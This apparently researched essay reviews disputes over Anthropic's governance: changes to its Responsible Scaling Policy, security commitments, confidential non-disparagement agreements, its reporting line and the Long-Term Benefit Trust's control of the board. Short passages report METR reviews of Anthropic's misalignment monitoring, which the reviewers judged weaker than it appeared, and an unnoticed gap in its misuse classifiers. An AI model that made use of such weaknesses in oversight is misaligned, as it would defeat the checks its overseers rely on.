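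Greenblatt was also suspicious of the timing, and accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Once a model reaches a threshold, a company can install the required safeguards, stop, or rewrite the rule to require only what is already in place. He asked why Anthropic would change the old standard if its security had met it. He could think of innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, and he gave Anthropic credit for listing its changes in public. He did not think the lower standard mattered much for Opus 4 itself. The evidence does not establish that Anthropic breached its policy, but outsiders had no way to rule out a breach.

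A critical article also charged that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without keeping its promise to define ASL-4. Hubinger called this false because the policy contained ASL-4 thresholds and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. He was right about the thresholds, but since version 2.0 "ASL" had meant a set of safeguards, and the thresholds only determined when a model needed them. Anthropic (2026) later described its higher ASLs as "largely undefined". However, the company had dropped the 2023 promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, so it broke no rule still in force when it released Opus 4.

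### Who counts as an insider

Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that the promise must cover espionage by those companies too, and doubted that Anthropic could keep it.

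Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the RSP at Anthropic, answered that the May change had put the threat outside the policy's scope. When Habryka followed up by email, Clinton cited the same change.

This defence works only if a cloud provider's staff can be "insiders". Habryka had asked five to fifteen people, and reported that none outside Anthropic found that reading natural. They took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would expand the exception from 50 to 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to support a broader meaning. He did not believe thousands of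 people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

Habryka replied that if only people with authorised access were sophisticated insiders, then most of the cloud providers' staff were not, so Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from them after all. Karnofsky thought those people would find theft very difficult, though he was not personally sure. He also said he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems when he had understood it to mean access to weights.

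The wording slightly favours Habryka, since the policy's list of attackers mentioned "internal employees" and no other kind of insider. He estimated a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him. But there was no neutral judge, and version 3.4 leaves questions of interpretation to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording, and said the episode had made him doubt whether such detailed rules were a good idea. Version 3.4 contains neither the list of attackers nor the definitions of insiders. Habryka had not thought Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and wrote that his concern was "the RSP meaning anything at all".

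### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the previous version with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The company no longer promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It said it made the change because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone.

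Karnofsky defended the change in a long personal post. He had developed the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and one commenter was astonished that so few replies mentioned his financial interest in the company.

His first reason was that the security targets were unachievable. People generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might well need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet that standard in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down like that on its own. A company that stopped to raise the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", he wrote, and its competitors would find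 it easier to attract money and staff.

He also thought the old rules distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk, because staff were under pressure to argue that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if admitting that it had might force the company to stop. The evidence could also remain unclear for a long time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

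Karnofsky denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal. METR's original description of RSPs had suggested an escape clause for cases where less careful developers rushed ahead. But he wished the first RSP "had not given as big an impression" that it was a unilateral commitment. He thought the policy had worked best when its demands were difficult but possible, and credited it with making Claude much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons.

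Habryka welcomed the candour but considered the change a broken promise. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. They had contrasted the RSP with the vaguer talk about the frontier and told him to hold Anthropic to it. He had also predicted that the company would weaken the ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, and said employees had dismissed the prediction as ignorance of cybersecurity. He exempted Karnofsky, whose comments he thought had been consistent.

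When another user argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise, Karnofsky conceded that this was probably partly true. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it. He had mostly seen one quotation from Hubinger.

That quotation came from a 2023 argument in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the promise to pause, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy takes". In 2026 he said he had been defending the clarity of the text, not denying that Anthropic might change it. He added that his case for RSPs had always depended on regulation, and that people should expect less from RSPs now that regulation seemed very unlikely.

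Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. He also noted that he and Hubinger had once set up a prediction market on the subject with no exception for changes to the RSP.

Hubinger is right that his 2023 post relied on regulation. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and Hubinger's answer gave no hint that the promise might not last. The case against Anthropic also rests on the company's own documents, not only on Hubinger and Habryka's unnamed employees. Although Anthropic had reserved the right to change its mind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 describes the old commitment as one made "without regard to whether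 other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Outside the forum, the research organisation GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for a company to be honest about constraints than to make commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk worth taking.

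Two conditional delays remain for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until it matches their precautions. Neither rule requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

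The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Those classifiers were the main achievement Karnofsky had credited to the old RSP.

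In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

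In November, after METR got much more access, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Under the old RSP, a disagreement about a threshold could have determined whether training had to stop. The new RSP allows work to continue while Anthropic and METR publish different views.

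Dario Amodei went further in September 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR cannot stop a model's release, but for the November review it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

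## Non-disparagement agreements and the means of raising concerns

Outside evaluators see only what Anthropic lets them see, so current and former employees are often best placed to notice a broken promise. In 2024 LessWrong users learned that some former employees were bound by non-disparagement agreements that they were not allowed to disclose.

### Kinds of agreement

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company believing that it tests its models carelessly. A duty of confidentiality stops her from revealing internal test results, but she can still use published information to argue that the tests are poor. A non-disparagement agreement bars her from criticising the company at all. If the agreement is secret, she can't tell anyone that she signed it, and people may mistake her silence for approval. Under the harshest version, she could lose her vested equity, the shares she has already earned,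 if she refuses to sign. That is much worse than losing a severance payment, which is usually extra money offered to departing employees.

OpenAI had the harshest non-disparagement terms. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that its exit agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge the agreement. She wrote that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2024). The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed since 2017, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. A former employee added that the threat to equity applied only to post-2019 staff.

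The post invited former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. But one commenter had to ask for permission before telling anyone about being released, because OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning that ban.

The post listed Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, among the people who might have signed. OpenAI later said it would keep mutual non-disparagement agreements, and one commenter guessed that these were mostly with Anthropic's founders.

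### Habryka's allegation and McCandlish's replies

By early July 2024, Oliver Habryka had written on LessWrong, based on private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar concealed agreements. He said the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

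The first replies from staff were weak evidence either way. One employee said they had reread their contract and found no non-disparagement clause, but another user pointed out that OpenAI's staff had first seen the clause in their exit paperwork. Someone who left Anthropic in June 2023 said they had neither signed such an agreement nor been offered one. Another user asked whether Habryka's source had broken a contract by telling him, and Habryka would not say. The question was fair, but outsiders can usually learn about a concealed agreement only if someone breaks a promise to keep it secret, unless the company releases the people who signed.

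Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then replied from a new account, and Clark confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had later decided that this conflicted with its mission, he said, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed could say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

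Habryka called the word "unclear" a "straightforward lie". He said the agreements he had seen explicitly forbade the signer to mention the non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his agreement had been "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, but added that McCandlish might not have known this. Anthropic then released Nanda from the whole agreement.

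In what appears to be another of his comments, Nanda said he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left in mid-2022 and did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, there were at least two such agreements. He also thought Anthropic had not acted that badly.

In a second reply, McCandlish wrote that the company was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said that anyone who had signed one could now disclose it, even if the agreement required secrecy. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements. Habryka objected that this still did not answer his question, and asked for a plain statement that Anthropic had used confidential agreements.

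Nanda's first-hand account settles that point better than anything McCandlish wrote. The word "unclear" was wrong for at least one agreement, and in his second reply McCandlish corrected the impression without admitting the mistake. There is no good evidence that he lied. He may have been describing ambiguous agreements without knowing about the explicit ones, as another commenter suggested.

### Were the clauses ordinary?

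A commenter who had run a start-up gave the most detailed defence. The commenter had received two severance templates, one from an investor's personnel department and one from a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. So did the top three templates in a Google search. The commenter also asked Claude, which estimated that 70–80% of start-ups used non-disparagement clauses and 80–90% used confidentiality clauses. Claude's estimate is weak evidence because it is a language model's guess, but the templates suggest that such clauses were common.

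Such clauses also have an ordinary purpose. A company that dismisses someone often can't explain why without risking a lawsuit or revealing private information about other staff, so it can't easily respond if that person complains publicly. Keeping the terms confidential stops other departing employees from demanding the same payment, but it can also unintentionally hide the non-disparagement clause. The commenter thought people who refused to sign would typically lose only a few weeks' or months' pay, a much smaller penalty than OpenAI's.

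This explains how the clauses could have got into Anthropic's contracts without any plan to silence critics. It is a weaker defence for keeping them, because Anthropic asks the public to trust it with a technology it considers dangerous and, as Habryka pointed out, presents itself as accountable to its employees. Another commenter noted that a company could protect itself with a much narrower contract. It could pay someone not to complain about being dismissed, but let them disclose the arrangement and criticise the company's conduct years later.

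The LessWrong user kave thought the clauses were less serious if a lawyer had included them unprompted and no employee had objected, but "quite bad" if Anthropic's leaders had insisted on keeping one after someone asked to remove it. In his 2025 post, Mikhail Samin reported that at least one employee had asked for such a change and that Anthropic had refused. His report counts against the first possibility, but he did not name the employee or say who had made the decision, so it does not settle whether Anthropic's leaders had insisted on the clause.

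Anthropic's timing also drew criticism. According to McCandlish, the company began removing the terms two weeks after the OpenAI story, before Habryka made his allegation. But it did not tell the public until his allegation forced it to, and one commenter argued that it should have disclosed the practice in May.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR and had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that other pressures discouraged criticism more than such agreements did. She said that confidentiality prevented people from using what they had seen inside a company, that companies could make life harder for a critic's colleagues or become less willing to collaborate, and that many researchers preferred to be neutral experts. She suggested that companies publish specific safety promises and let employees attach corrections anonymously.

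McCandlish's replies left several questions open:

- **How many people signed.** Habryka declined to give even a rough number, to protect his sources.
- **Whether people who resigned had to sign.** Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and Habryka accepted that this could make Anthropic's practice narrower than he had assumed. He asked whether people who left voluntarily also received such offers, and got no clear answer.
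- **Whether the waiver covered other criticism.** McCandlish promised not to enforce the agreements against people with safety concerns. Nanda asked about everything else. His own release covered everything, but he said that the position of other signers remained unclear.

A former employee who wants to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, would have to decide whether that counts as a safety concern.

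### The reporting line

McCandlish also mentioned an internal line through which employees could anonymously report breaches of the RSP. When someone asked how it worked, an Anthropic employee explained that an internal link led to a two-page policy on who could report what, and from there to a reporting platform run by another company. The platform was open to the public, so people could use it from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. They could upload documents, and they received a random password that let them return to read and answer messages.

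Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Anyone who did not trust him could instead send a report to the board, where Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was responsible for it. She is the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so a complaint about him could go to her. One user suggested adding a board member from outside the family. The employee thought either Amodei would hear a complaint fairly, but agreed that contacting Daniela about Dario might be uncomfortable and promised to propose the change.

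An anonymous report would also identify its author if only one person could know about the problem, and the only protection the employee could point to was the company's promise not to retaliate. The employee said they would normally just raise a concern in an internal chat channel. The reporting line exists for people who don't feel able to do that, though the channel may work well for routine questions.

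Another commenter asked where Anthropic employees could raise concerns outside the company. The employee who replied said this was mainly a question for governments, and saw no obvious reason for officials to investigate a breach of a voluntary policy. The commenter was more concerned about dangers to national security, whether or not they involved a breach of the RSP, and doubted that existing whistleblower offices had staff who understood AI.

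The thread then turned to whether anyone could act on a serious complaint about Dario Amodei. The employee replied that executives answer to the board, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have appointed most of the board "from late this year" (2024). The Trust's appointees did not become a majority until April 2026.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is Anthropic's main answer to the worry that investors or executives will put profit ahead of safety. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold Class T shares, which have no economic value but let them elect and remove some directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out the original design, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic must also give them advance notice of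 certain major decisions.

Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the Trust was a meaningful check. When he wrote, it had appointed one of the three directors it could have, and it had only three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. He thought the trustees seemed thoughtful and public-spirited, but that this did not qualify them to judge Anthropic's safety decisions.

An article paraphrasing Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, also troubled Greenblatt. It said that even directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Greenblatt thought this legal claim was probably wrong, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public mission alongside profit. He thought the directors could dismiss Amodei and win in court if they had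 fairly considered stockholders' interests. But he took the article as evidence that the Trust would not be a strong check in practice.

He suggested giving the Trust its own lawyers and technical staff, and an employee who could pass it information without going through the chief executive. He also wanted Anthropic's leaders to say whether they would fight a dismissal.

Another concern was that stockholders might be able to abolish the Trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. In the 2024 thread, Zach Stein-Perlman, another LessWrong user, had asked Anthropic to publish that agreement after McCandlish invited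 people to keep up the pressure.

### The board in 2026

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board, giving Trust-appointed directors a majority. The majority lasted until 22 May, when another Trust appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned. On 7 October his seat was still empty, and by loops's count the Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors: Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

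Even this count is partly guesswork. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had chosen him, and loops inferred it by elimination. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, at first made the same inference but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, as a Trust appointee. The supposedly independent majority would then include her.

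The Trust's membership has also been unstable. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive. By 21 October the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). One seat was vacant.

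Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust is meant to have. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Kingston made a similar complaint before Stubbs joined, but noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

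The filing also describes new voting rules for the public company. The Trust would generally elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders would hold a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Other employees would receive shares with votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic began presenting the share sale to investors on 10 November.
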